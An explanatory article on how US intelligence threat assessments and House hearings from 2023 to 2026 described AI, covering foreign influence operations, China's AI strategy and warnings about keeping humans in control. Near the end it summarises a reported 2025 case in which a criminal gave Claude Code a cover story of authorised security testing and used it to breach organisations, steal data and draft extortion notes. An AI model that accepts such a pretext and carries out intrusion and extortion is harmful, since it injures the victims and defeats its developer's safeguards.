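# AI in the House Intelligence Committee's worldwide threats hearings and the US Annual Threat Assessment, 2023 to 2026

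## What are the Annual Threat Assessment and the House worldwide threats hearing?

The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is the yearly report in which the US Intelligence Community (IC), a group of 18 organisations, tells Congress what it sees as the main threats to the United States. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those organisations, publishes it in unclassified form, in recent years in March. At about the same time, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the heads of the largest agencies testify on it in public before the intelligence committees of both chambers. The session before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (HPSCI) is called the worldwide threats hearing.

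A claim about artificial intelligence can enter the public record through the written report, the Director's spoken statement, or an official's answer to a member's question. These carry different weight because the agencies coordinate the report among themselves, while an answer comes from one official speaking under a time limit.

### The legal duty

The hearing is an old custom that became a legal duty on 27 December 2020, under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021. Matishak (2020), in *December 22, 2020*, a POLITICO article on that year's spending package, reported that intelligence leaders had pushed to avoid testifying in public under President Trump, and that the House had not held such a hearing since 2016. In response, the House Intelligence Committee included a mandate for a yearly threat briefing in its own bill, as described in its *House Report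 116-565*.

Section 617, codified at 50 U.S.C. 3043b, requires the Director, in coordination with the agency heads, to send a report on worldwide threats to the House and Senate intelligence and Armed Services committees by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex allowed only to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the Director must testify on the report in an open hearing, along with any agency heads the committees choose in consultation with the Director. Testimony that would expose sources and methods can be given in a closed hearing immediately afterwards.

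The law does not require the agencies to write about any particular subject, even China or terrorism, so they decide how much space to give AI each year.

### A House hearing, step by step

The chair speaks first. On 12 March 2024 the chair, Mike Turner, a Republican from Ohio, welcomed five witnesses, described the threats as he saw them and asked for "direct and succinct" replies, according to the prepared text from the House Intelligence Committee (2024). He then yielded to the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), Jim Himes, a Democrat from Connecticut. Himes's remarks from the year before, in Vote Smart's *Ranking Member Himes Delivers Opening Statement at Committee Hearing on Worldwide Threats* (2023), follow the usual pattern of covering North Korea, Iran, Russia and China in turn before "a word on technology". Anything about AI in these two speeches is a politician's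 view that the agencies have not vouched for.

The DNI then makes a statement on behalf of all the agencies, and the other witnesses normally speak only to answer questions. The statement is a separate text from the report. ODNI's *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (2023), the Senate version, covers only some of the report's subjects. It discusses four hostile or rival states, then climate change, terrorism and emerging technologies. A subject that fills a page of the report may get one sentence in the statement or be left out.

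Members then ask questions in turns of about five minutes, alternating between the parties, and the answers count against the member's time. A member who asks about AI therefore gives up the chance to ask about a war or a scandal, and one long reply can use up the whole turn. A witness who lacks the facts or the time may promise an answer "for the record", meaning a written reply to the committee after the hearing, which people watching never hear.

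A closed session follows the open hearing. In 2022 the open hearing began at 10 a.m. and the closed one was scheduled for 1:30 p.m., according to an advisory from the House Intelligence Committee (2022). Witnesses can therefore decline to answer a question in public and offer to take it up later that day. This is often a proper answer, but it means the public record has nothing further on the point.

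The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence holds its own worldwide threats hearing, usually a day before the House hearing. In 2023 it met on 8 March, chaired by Mark Warner, a Democrat, and heard the same five witnesses the House would hear the next day (transcript in Senate Intelligence Committee, *Senate Hearing 118-98*). In 2024 it met on the afternoon of 11 March and heard six witnesses, adding the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Open Hearing*, 2024). In both years ODNI released the report to the public on the day of the Senate hearing (ODNI news releases, 2023 and 2024). House members therefore had a night to read the published version, and they questioned witnesses who had already answered senators' questions about it.

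The table below lists the four House hearings. For 2023, The Independent names the five witnesses and The Daily Signal quotes Turner opening the session as chairman.

| House hearing | Chair | Ranking member | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Mike Turner | Jim Himes | Avril Haines (DNI), William Burns (CIA), Christopher Wray (FBI), Paul Nakasone (National Security Agency), Scott Berrier (Defense Intelligence Agency) |
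| 12 March 2024 | Mike Turner | Jim Himes | Avril Haines (DNI), William Burns (CIA), Christopher Wray (FBI), Timothy Haugh (National Security Agency), Jeffrey Kruse (Defense Intelligence Agency) |
| 26 March 2025 | Rick Crawford | Jim Himes | Tulsi Gabbard (DNI), John Ratcliffe (CIA), Kash Patel (FBI), Timothy Haugh (National Security Agency), Jeffrey Kruse (Defense Intelligence Agency) |
| 19 March 2026 | Rick Crawford | Jim Himes | Tulsi Gabbard (DNI), John Ratcliffe (CIA), Kash Patel (FBI), and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency |

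Haines was DNI under President Biden and left with that administration in January 2025. Gabbard, Trump's choice, took over the next month and resigned in 2026. Bill Pulte, who also ran the federal housing finance regulator, then filled the post temporarily. On 28 July 2026 the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission and US attorney in New York, by 51 votes to 47 (Roll Call, *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence*, 2026). CBS News' *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief* (2026) described the vote as party-line. Clayton had been sworn in by 3 August, the date of a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (*Jay Clayton sworn in as US director of national intelligence*, 2026).

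Clayton has not yet presented an assessment, and the next one will come from a smaller office. Roll Call reported that on the day of the vote, Pulte announced another round of dismissals and said it would leave the staff about 30% smaller than it had been some weeks earlier.

### Who writes the report, and how fresh it is

The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, drafts the assessment. Its members are the National Intelligence Officers, senior analysts who each cover a region or subject and work with analysts across the agencies. The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) adds that the Council also worked with "foreign and external partners and experts". The matching sentence in the 2026 edition mentions only the agencies and the wider US government. The sentence may simply have been shortened, but a drop in outside consultation would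 matter for AI, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities.

All four editions focus on the next year, and from 2024 the wording is "primarily during the next year". Each introduction allows exceptions for cases where early attention may prevent something worse. Ten-year forecasts about AI are therefore at the edge of the report's scope.

Each edition also gives a cut-off date for new information: 18 January 2023, 22 January 2024, 18 March 2025 and 14 March 2026. The first two reports are dated 6 February 2023 and 5 February 2024, the Mondays required by law, but ODNI published them a month later. The published versions of the later two cannot have met the deadline, because their cut-off dates fall about six weeks after it.

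Because of the delay, the later reports were much more current when the House discussed them. The House hearing came 50 days after the cut-off in both 2023 and 2024, but only eight days after it in 2025 and five in 2026. Seven weeks is a long time in AI. At the 2023 cut-off, ChatGPT had been public for only seven weeks.

### What "probably" and "almost certainly" mean

Intelligence analysts use a fixed vocabulary, called estimative language, to say how likely something is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines this vocabulary in two parallel rows of terms covering seven bands of probability.

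| Probability | First row of terms | Second row of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain |

The foreword of the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment states as fact that AI and biotechnology are advancing rapidly, then adds that the convergence of scientific fields "probably will result in further significant breakthroughs". On the scale, "probably" means a 55 to 80% chance, while "almost certainly" would have meant at least 95%. If the analysts are well calibrated, 20 to 45 of every hundred "probably" judgements should turn out wrong, compared with one to five of every hundred "almost certainly" judgements.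 The difference is deliberate. A single bullet point on China in the same report says that domestic troubles "probably will hinder" the leadership's ambitions, while economic growth "almost certainly will continue slowing".

Many sentences about technology have no probability band. In the 2023 report, the convergence of emerging technologies "is likely to create" breakthroughs, which means a probability of 55 to 80%. These breakthroughs "could lead to" new threats, but "could" is not on the list and means only that something is possible. In the foreword to the 2026 report, AI and quantum computing are "expected to have a significant impact on national security", which sounds firm, but "expected" has no assigned probability either.

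The directive distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the topic, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids stating both a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also discourages mixing the two rows of terms, but the reports do mix them, and a reader can treat "likely" and "probably" as the same claim.

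Analysts may not think strictly in these bands. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the framework, and called it restrictive and cumbersome. The same writer defined "unlikely" as under 30%, while the official band runs from 20 to 45%. This is one person's experience, much of it with quick everyday work, and a report that every agency reviews is probably worded more carefully. Still, the percentages are best read as what the words are supposed to mean. They are even less reliable as a guide to spoken testimony, because the directive governs analytic products and a witness who says "likely" to a member of Congress may just be talking normally.

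### Where AI can appear in each report

The layout has changed almost every year, and with it the room for AI.

The 2023 report begins with a chapter each on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then turns to climate change and health. A section called "Developments in Technology" starts on page 26, under the heading "Additional Transnational Issues". It opens with AI and biotechnology, and the next section covers digital repression and malign influence. AI could also come up in a country chapter, and the one on China has a part on technology and economics.

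The 2024 report keeps this basic structure, with the states first and the general passage, now called "Disruptive Technology", on page 30 among the transnational issues. China again has its own technology passage, and its military section also mentions AI.

The 2025 edition no longer has the general passage. It sorts threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug traffickers, terrorists and other criminals, then covering China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the cooperation among them. In this structure, AI appears as something an adversary wants or uses. There is no obvious place for a danger not tied to a particular actor, such as an AI system that fails or escapes its makers' control.

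The 2026 report reverses this. "Technological Challenges" comes straight after the opening chapter on the homeland, with AI under its own heading on page 12 and quantum computing on page 13. The chapter is only two pages long, but it comes before the military, cyber and nuclear threats and before every country.

The 2023 and 2024 introductions say that the order of topics does not necessarily show their importance. The 2025 and 2026 introductions omit that sentence. The omission does not make the order a ranking, but the 2026 assessment says that it puts the homeland first, and someone had to decide to move AI from page 30 to page 12. Foreign influence became less prominent. Malign influence appeared in a heading in 2023 but has no entry in the 2026 table of contents.

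## What has the assessment said about AI in foreign influence operations?

Of the four reports, only those from 2024 and 2025 tie AI directly to influence operations, which are foreign efforts, often covert, to shape opinion, policy or votes in another country. The assessment usually calls this "malign influence". Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, helps such efforts by making false articles, invented people and deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures or recordings) cheap to produce.

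The table lists the claims they make. "Stated as fact" means that the sentence has no word of probability.

| Report | Actor | Claim about AI | Kind of claim | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | China | "experimenting with generative AI" in influence activity | Observed use | Stated as fact |
| 2024 | Russia's influence actors | "may use" generative AI to reach Western audiences | Possibility | No probability given |
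| 2024 | Russia | Creating deepfakes | Observed use | Stated as fact |
| 2024 | Russia | "developing the capability to fool experts" | Work in progress | Stated as fact |
| 2024 | Governments in general | Using generative AI to repress critics abroad | Forecast | "Likely" (55–80%) |
| 2025 | China's military | Using large language models for fake news and false personas | Plan | "Probably" (55–80%) |
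| 2025 | China | Fielding AI to improve influence work and "avoid detection" | Use under way | No probability of its own |
| 2025 | Pro-China online actors | AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 | Observed use | Stated as fact |
| 2025 | Russia | "highly-capable deepfakes" for influence operations | Observed use | Stated as fact |

### 2023: close to the subject

In the 2023 report, ODNI did not use the terms "generative AI" or "deepfake", or say that any foreign state was using AI to influence people. It came closest in the last line of the section on China's malign influence, where it wrote that China was rapidly improving its AI and big data analytics, "which could expand beyond domestic use". The line's position suggests a link with influence, but ODNI specified no use and gave no probability. In the 2024 report, ODNI repeated nearly the same sentence in a separate section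 on Chinese spying, this time ending it with "for intelligence operations", so the analysts were probably thinking of sifting data and tracking people in 2023 as well.

Two general passages also come close to describing AI in influence operations. According to the technology section, analyzing massive amounts of data could "shape political discourse through disinformation operations". The section added that adversaries were collecting data, including personal information on Americans, partly to make influence operations more effective. This is about knowing whom to target, and the bullet does not mention AI. The section on digital repression forecasts that states' malicious use of digital technology "will become more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex". That part of the forecast is not hedged. "Automated" could cover machine-written propaganda, but the tools the section goes on to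 describe are mostly censorship, surveillance and spyware.

ODNI ranked Russia among the most serious foreign influence threats to the United States. Its account of Russian methods covers state media, proxy websites and social media but does not mention AI.

### 2024: experiments and deepfakes

ODNI cited China's experiments with generative AI as a sign of "a higher degree of sophistication" in its influence activity, but did not describe what the experiments produced or who saw the results. The report's next sentence is about TikTok accounts, run by a Chinese propaganda arm, that reportedly targeted candidates of both parties before the 2022 US midterm elections. That sentence does not mention AI, so the accounts may not be an example of the experiments.

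The assessment treats Russia's use of generative AI for influence operations as a possibility in one passage and as a fact in another. The Russia chapter says on page 17 that influence actors "may use" the technology. The bullet just above says Moscow will "probably" attempt to affect the 2024 US elections, but the analysts give no probability that AI will play a part in that attempt. The technology passage on page 31 says Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes", which are a product of generative AI.

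The two passages most likely differ because they concern different audiences. The Russia chapter is about Western audiences, while the technology passage names people in war zones and unstable political environments as possible high-value targets. On that reading, the agencies had seen Russian deepfakes but did not claim that Russia was aiming them at American voters. The ability to fool experts was also still in development, but a fake that experts can detect can still mislead an ordinary viewer.

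The 2024 assessment also lists "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" among the possible unintended consequences of advances in AI, without attributing them to any actor.

The forecast about repression concerns governments that threaten, spy on or attack their critics and emigrants in other countries, including the United States. The matching sentence in the 2023 assessment singled out automated surveillance and "identity resolution", which means linking scattered data to one person. The 2024 assessment replaced them with generative AI but did not explain how a government would use it. The figure that follows, at least 74 countries contracting for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, is evidence about hacking phones and computers, not about generative AI. The forecast also covers "the next several years", well beyond the report's main focus on the year ahead.

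### What officials told the Senate in 2024

Officials went further than the report when they testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 11 March 2024, the day before the House hearing. *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), an article on the defence news site Defense One, quotes three of them.

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, testified that Russia was "deploying AI tools" in its influence efforts in Ukraine. She was describing observed use, which fits the report's remark about war zones. William Burns, then head of the CIA, said that threat actors in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos "aimed at inspiring lone-wolf attacks" in response to the war in Gaza. This added to the 2024 report, whose terrorism pages do not mention AI.

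Brett Holmgren of the State Department, who did not appear before the House, predicted that generative AI would "lower the barrier" to election interference for states and other groups with few resources.

Haines returned to the subject at a Senate hearing on election threats, which is not part of the House record. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, she named two developments that allow "more sophisticated influence operations at larger scale": deepfakes of candidates and the rise of commercial firms that foreign actors use to hide their part in an operation.

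### 2025: plans and examples

The 2025 report makes the most specific claims of the four. Its best-known claim is that China's military "probably plans to use" large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. ODNI listed four purposes: to generate "information deception attacks", create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks". It did not define the first or the last, though the last may refer to hacking.

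"Probably" here refers to whether a plan exists. The analysts did not estimate whether the military would carry it out or whether anyone would believe the results. The judgement appears in the passage on Chinese technology, which has five paragraphs on chips, biotechnology and industrial policy, so a reader who went straight to the pages on influence would miss it.

The Annual Threat Assessment also states that Beijing "is likely to feel emboldened" to use malign influence more often, "particularly as it fields AI". The word "likely" applies to Beijing's confidence, while the fielding of AI is presented as already happening. The previous year's assessment had described China as experimenting with AI, so the wording had moved from trials to use.

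The other claim is the only example in the four reports of a specific AI-assisted influence campaign. ODNI stated as fact that in 2024 pro-China online actors used AI-generated news anchors, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to sow division over drug use, immigration and abortion. It offered the case as an example of what "PRC actors" (People's Republic of China) can do, but "pro-China" is a looser term that does not establish that the government ran the accounts. There is also no figure for how many people saw this material.

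In its 2025 report, ODNI wrote that Russia was making deepfakes "to spread misinformation, conduct malign influence operations, and stoke further fear". Defense One later wrote that the report "didn't describe the intent or consequences" of Russian deepfakes. That was wrong about the intent, which ODNI's sentence states, but right about the consequences. The report names no target, example or effect. It also drops the earlier phrase about fooling experts, and calling the deepfakes "highly-capable" doesn't establish whether Russia had succeeded in fooling them.

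The line about deepfakes again appears in a passage on technology. The section on Russia's malign influence does not mention AI, although it forecasts that such activities "will almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume". The equivalent section on Iran does not mention AI either. Its main example is from June 2024, when an Iranian officer used a hacked email account to try to gain access to Donald Trump's campaign.

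The 2025 edition had already dropped the forecast that governments would use generative AI against critics abroad. The forecast was part of a general chapter on transnational issues, which that edition does not have.

### The missing subject in 2026

The 2026 report came out on 18 March. Defense One wrote the same day that neither the report nor that day's Senate hearing made "meaningful mention" of AI's role in election interference, disinformation or the advance of autocracy. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, an analysis for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a British think tank, also considers the absence of AI in disinformation and elections a significant omission. But The National Interest's *AI Is Top National Security Concern of 2026, Intelligence Community Says* (2026) opens by saying that the report highlighted the dangers of AI "for spreading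 false information".

The full text, including the regional chapters, supports Defense One and Kozlowskyj. ODNI used the word "disinformation" once, on page 27, in a list of Russia's "gray zone tools", meaning hostile acts short of open war. The list runs from cyber attacks to sabotage and does not include AI. On page 8, ODNI writes that Islamist terrorists turn to "information operations" to spread propaganda, and on page 9 it describes their short online content, again without mentioning AI. The text never uses "deepfake" or "misinformation", and the only elections it mentions are those planned in Haiti.

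The AI pages come closest to discussing foreign influence operations when they define generative AI as able to create "realistic video and audio". That ability makes deepfakes possible, but the next sentences are about global interest in the technology and the need for human control. The National Interest's description would fit the 2024 report better.

The 2026 assessment added a heading for AI but no longer covers influence operations, so the claims about AI's use in them are gone too. The 2025 report had sections on malign influence by China, Russia and Iran, and the 2026 report has none. It could still have mentioned deepfakes elsewhere, since the 2024 and 2025 reports both covered Russian deepfakes in a passage on technology.

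Kozlowskyj points out that the report also leaves out Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese cyber campaigns against US infrastructure that the 2025 edition had named. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the report understates cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. If these critics are right, the missing material on influence operations may be part of a generally milder account of America's rivals and have little to do with AI.

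### The case for leaving it out

ODNI does not explain the omission in the report, but the foreword contains a possible defence. In it, ODNI warns against assuming that every problem "directly threatens us or is of equal importance", and asks that "we think prudently and prioritize our efforts". It also cites the National Security Strategy, the president's formal statement of security aims, for the view that American strengths make some threats less acute. Intelligence agencies work for policymakers, so it is reasonable for them to focus on what those policymakers care about most, and a fake news anchor with a small audience may matter too little to include alongside missiles and fentanyl.

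This defence is limited because the same passage of the foreword also warns against "underrating those threats that do impinge on our freedom and our interests", and a foreign attempt to sway American voters would seem to be such a threat. The report also had space for China's ban on Japanese seafood and the size of Russia's icebreaker fleet.

The other argument is political: the Trump administration holds that government work against disinformation had become censorship of Americans. Trump made that accusation in an executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Defense One, taking the opposite view, describes what followed as the dismantling of efforts against misinformation, citing pressure on social media companies to stop moderating content and on universities to end monitoring programmes, and the closure of a key State Department office.

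ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center brought together the agencies' intelligence on foreign influence operations, including threats to elections. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0 that would close the centre as a separate office. ODNI called the centre redundant and said other parts of the government would take over its core functions.

The censorship argument is strongest against officials who press companies to remove Americans' posts, and weaker as a reason not to report what Russia or China is doing, because describing a foreign operation doesn't remove anyone's post. It also can't explain the omission alone, because the 2025 report, published two months after the executive order under the same president and Director, contained the most detailed claims about AI and influence of the four. The centre lost its separate role between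 that report and the next. The timing suggests a connection, since a subject without a dedicated office has fewer people to argue for including it, but there is no direct evidence of how the decision was made.

### What an omission can show

The 2026 report omits the earlier judgements but does not withdraw them. The agencies did not write that China had given up its plans or that Russian deepfakes had failed, so the omission is not evidence that the threat has shrunk. Nor does it prove political interference. Analysts may have judged the subject less urgent, managers may have cut it, or the agencies may have kept it for classified briefings. The last explanation is the least convincing, because ODNI had published such claims two years in a row.

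Others still took the threat seriously. The day before the report came out, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level", according to Defense One. *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed people between 30 April and 15 July. Respondents ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats to US national security, behind adversarial misuse. This is evidence of what people worry about, but it cannot replace an intelligence judgement on what foreign states are doing.

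The report focused on the coming year, which included the US midterm elections of November 2026, but gave Congress and the public no estimate of whether foreign states would use AI to interfere in them.

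## What has it said about China's AI ambitions and the dangers of AI itself?

ODNI has written far more about China's effort to lead the world in AI than about its use of AI for propaganda. It barely mentioned that effort in 2023, but by 2025 it was reporting that China aimed to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. ODNI also warned broadly about the dangers of AI itself, whoever uses it, in 2023 and 2024. It barely did so in 2025, then warned again in 2026, this time calling for humans to stay in control.

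| Report | China's aim in AI | China's chips | Chinese military use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None stated | Dozens of new factories planned, mostly for older technology | None described |
| 2024 | AI is one of five priorities in a drive to become a technological superpower | Progress at 7 nanometres, with trouble expected in mass production | Research on missile guidance, target recognition and autonomous systems |
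| 2025 | To displace the United States as "most influential AI power by 2030" | The same, plus research towards 3 nanometres | "Intelligent weapons", and probable plans to use language models for deception |
| 2026 | To displace the United States as "global AI leader by 2030" | No account of what China can make | None described |

### From hardware to a strategy

The China chapter of ODNI's *2023 Annual Threat Assessment Report* (2023) mentions AI once, in a line on data analytics at the end of its passage on influence operations. ODNI called China the "top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness", but the evidence it gave was about hardware. China had 11% of the world's chip-making capacity in 2019, with 18% forecast for 2025. Most of its planned factories were for older kinds of chip, because Western export controls had made the newest ones hard to produce. ODNI also listed 173 of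 the world's most powerful supercomputers in China and 128 in the United States as of June 2022. Those counts show computing capacity but don't help much in judging which country has the better AI.

A year later, ODNI named AI as one of five technologies that Beijing was prioritizing in a "whole-of-government effort" to innovate at home and rely less on foreign suppliers. The others were energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. ODNI also reported that a state-owned enterprise had "signaled its intention" to invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, a sum to be split among AI, advanced chips, biotechnology and new materials.

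The 2024 report is also the first to describe military uses, with China's military researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. ODNI did not write that any of these was in service, but it called Chinese civilian firms "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. The 2025 report repeats the sentence about these firms word for word.

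Chips were the weak point in China's AI ambitions. China was making progress on 7-nanometre chips, but ODNI expected it to struggle to make them well and in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The nanometre figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. ODNI kept this judgement almost unchanged in 2025, adding that China had used older deep ultraviolet machines it already had and that researchers were exploring ways to reach 3 nanometres with them. Both reports describe the 7-nanometre chips as being for phones and cryptocurrency mining, which leaves open whether China could make the processors that train large AI models.

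The 2024 report includes a projection that China would make 40% of all 28-nanometre chips, an older type, by 2025. The 2025 report puts China's share of the world's factory capacity for logic chips of that generation and older at 39.3%. The projection seems to have been about right, although it was for chips made rather than factory capacity.

The biggest change in substance came in 2025, when ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030. ODNI applied that phrase only to the strategy's existence and gave no odds of success. The judgement was fairly safe, because China's government had published a plan in 2017 that set 2030 as its target for world leadership. The surrounding sentences are more informative. They describe a boom in Chinese generative AI models, hundreds of billions of dollars of government investment in priority technologies,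 and the theft of hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America.

House members heard a much weaker version on 26 March 2025. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to the HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2025) mentions AI once, as one of several industries in which China "aims to compete", along with older chips, genetic sequencing and medical supplies. It omits the 2030 strategy described in the report.

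In 2026 ODNI restated China's aim without a probability term. The change is mostly in wording, since "global AI leader" and "most influential AI power" mean much the same thing, and "aims to" describes the same intention. The description of China as "the most capable competitor" in AI is new, but it only ranks China above other challengers and doesn't show how close China is to the United States, which ODNI places in the lead in the same paragraph.

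The substantive change is the attention to how widely AI is used. ODNI wrote that China is "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. This matters because a country that widely uses a slightly weaker model in its factories and hospitals may gain more from AI than one that has the best model but uses it little.

The first three reports each included theft among China's methods of acquiring technology, but the 2026 list of what China is using to spread AI does not include it. The 2026 report does say that Beijing is speeding up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. It also says Beijing is giving priority to a "productive, stable economic relationship" with Washington, and the report's gentler account of China's technology policy is consistent with that.

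None of the four reports estimates how far Chinese models trail American ones. As of December 2026, the best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are months behind the strongest American models. That gap fits the phrase "most capable competitor", but it is smaller than a reader might expect after two years of statements about China's trouble with chips.

### The dangers of the technology

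In both 2023 and 2024, the general passage on technology opens with the concern that AI and biotechnology are advancing too fast for the rules to keep up. In 2023, ODNI wrote that new technologies were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". In 2024, it wrote that the pace made it "challenging" to shape norms on "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics". The later wording is softer and no longer mentions dangerous outcomes. The change came over ChatGPT's first full year, so it seems unlikely that the analysts had become less worried, and they may just have wanted more diplomatic wording.

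Further down the page, the 2024 report lists "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons" among the possible unintended consequences of AI, without naming an actor or giving a probability. It doesn't explain how AI would help to make a chemical weapon, but the next few lines suggest one way. There, ODNI praises AI for drug discovery, because models can predict how a compound might behave in the body and save laboratory work on dead ends. Someone could use a model that screens out poisonous compounds to look for them instead. The report's passage on chemical weapons, two pages later, covers Syrian, Russian and North Korean use and does not mention AI.

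The 2025 assessment dropped the references to viruses and chemical weapons, along with the general passage on technology. Its remaining discussion of AI was mainly about battlefield use, in the chapter on Russia. ODNI called Russia's AI applications "nascent" and wrote that Russia had demonstrated AI-enabled anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. It judged that military use of AI "probably will further hone" Russian tactics for any future conflict with the United States or its NATO allies. Defense One later described this as Moscow's "pioneering use of AI", a much stronger description than "nascent".

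In its 2026 report, ODNI wrote that combatants in recent conflicts had used AI to influence targeting and streamline decisions, which it called "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". It did not name the combatants or the conflicts. Three pages later, in the military chapter, it wrote that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". The two statements can both be true, but the report gives no settled view of how much AI changes war. In the same chapter, ODNI expected drones, combined with commercial imagery and AI, to put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries.

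In the 2026 report, ODNI also warned that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", a point that the technology passages of 2023 and 2024 had not made. This reads more like advice than an intelligence judgement, because ODNI did not describe how humans might lose control or how likely that is. It also called for "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before wide deployment. The uses it referred to include weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles and intelligence analysis, so the warning covers the agencies' own AI, whether or not ODNI intended it to.

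Defense One said in its headline about the report that US intelligence had elevated AI "as a top global threat". The early position of the AI chapter supports this. But AI is not among the agencies' "top concerns" for the homeland, which the report lists as organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers and weapons of mass destruction.

The most serious gap is in the 2026 chapter on weapons of mass destruction, which does not mention AI. ODNI warned there that advances in "bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, and genomic editing" could lead to novel biological threats or to accidental releases of pathogens. The 2023 and 2024 reports list the same four fields in the same order, and the sentence hardly changed between 2023 and 2026 even though AI changed enormously. Bioinformatics is the computer analysis of biological data, so the term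 could cover some specialised AI tools, but it would not normally cover a general-purpose model that guides an untrained person through laboratory work.

### What Gabbard told the House in 2026

Gabbard presented the report to the House on 19 March, the day after it came out, in noticeably sharper language (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

| Subject | Written report | House statement |
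|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must "maintain control of the machines" | Machines "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people" |
| Cyber operations | AI has "the potential" to influence attack and defence | AI "will likely accelerate" the threats |
| Adoption at scale | A source of China's strength | A source of "serious risks" in itself |
| AI in recent conflicts | "A significant shift" in warfare | A sign of "likely threats" on the battlefield |
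| China | "Most capable competitor", aiming to lead by 2030 | The same |

Gabbard told members that the briefing conveyed the agencies' assessments, not her own opinions, so the line about autonomous machines is formally the view of the whole Intelligence Community. It is still hard to know how much weight to give it, because she introduced the judgement on China with "the IC assesses" but not the one on machines, and "may threaten to" is doubly hedged. The sentence could also refer to an enemy's drones as easily as to an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

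The difference on cyber threats matters more. Gabbard gave the House a forecast about AI in cyber operations and backed it with a real case, while the report links the two only in half a sentence of its AI section. Its cyber chapter, on pages 16 and 17, never mentions AI. In that chapter, ODNI noted that ransomware groups, which extort money by locking or stealing data, are moving to faster, higher-volume attacks, but did not discuss whether AI is helping them.

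Mark Montgomery and Johanna Yang of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained in The National Interest that the report "hedges" on specific, ongoing cyber operations. They still gave its broader cyber analysis a strong grade and praised the technology chapter for connecting AI and quantum computing with the defence of critical infrastructure, though the chapter doesn't mention infrastructure. Their complaint applies well to the report's treatment of AI. The agencies could have cited a specific AI-assisted operation that was more than six months old by the report's cut-off date, but it appeared only in the Director's speech.

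### The extortion case of August 2025

Gabbard said that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used "an AI tool" to extort money from foreign governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. The statement doesn't name the tool, but the month, the method and the list of victims match the first case in the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

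According to Anthropic, a cybercriminal used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month. The criminal gave it an instruction file with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, harvested passwords and helped to disguise malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also extracted the victims' data and sorted it by what would bring in money.

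The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude Code had taken, rather than locking the victims' systems as ordinary ransomware groups do. The model analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for each victim. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a detector for this kind of activity.

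Defense One, reporting on the Senate hearing of 18 March, wrote that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation. In her House statement she referred only to "cyber actors", and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, used the same words in its account of the testimony. Anthropic did not blame any state. Its simulated version of the criminal's instruction file includes a request to communicate in Russian, which is at most weak evidence against a link to China. The company's report also describes a separate case of a Chinese hacker who used Claude, which may explain the confusion. Without better evidence, the extortion case should count as a criminal's misuse of an American product, not as evidence about China's AI.

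### After the report's cut-off

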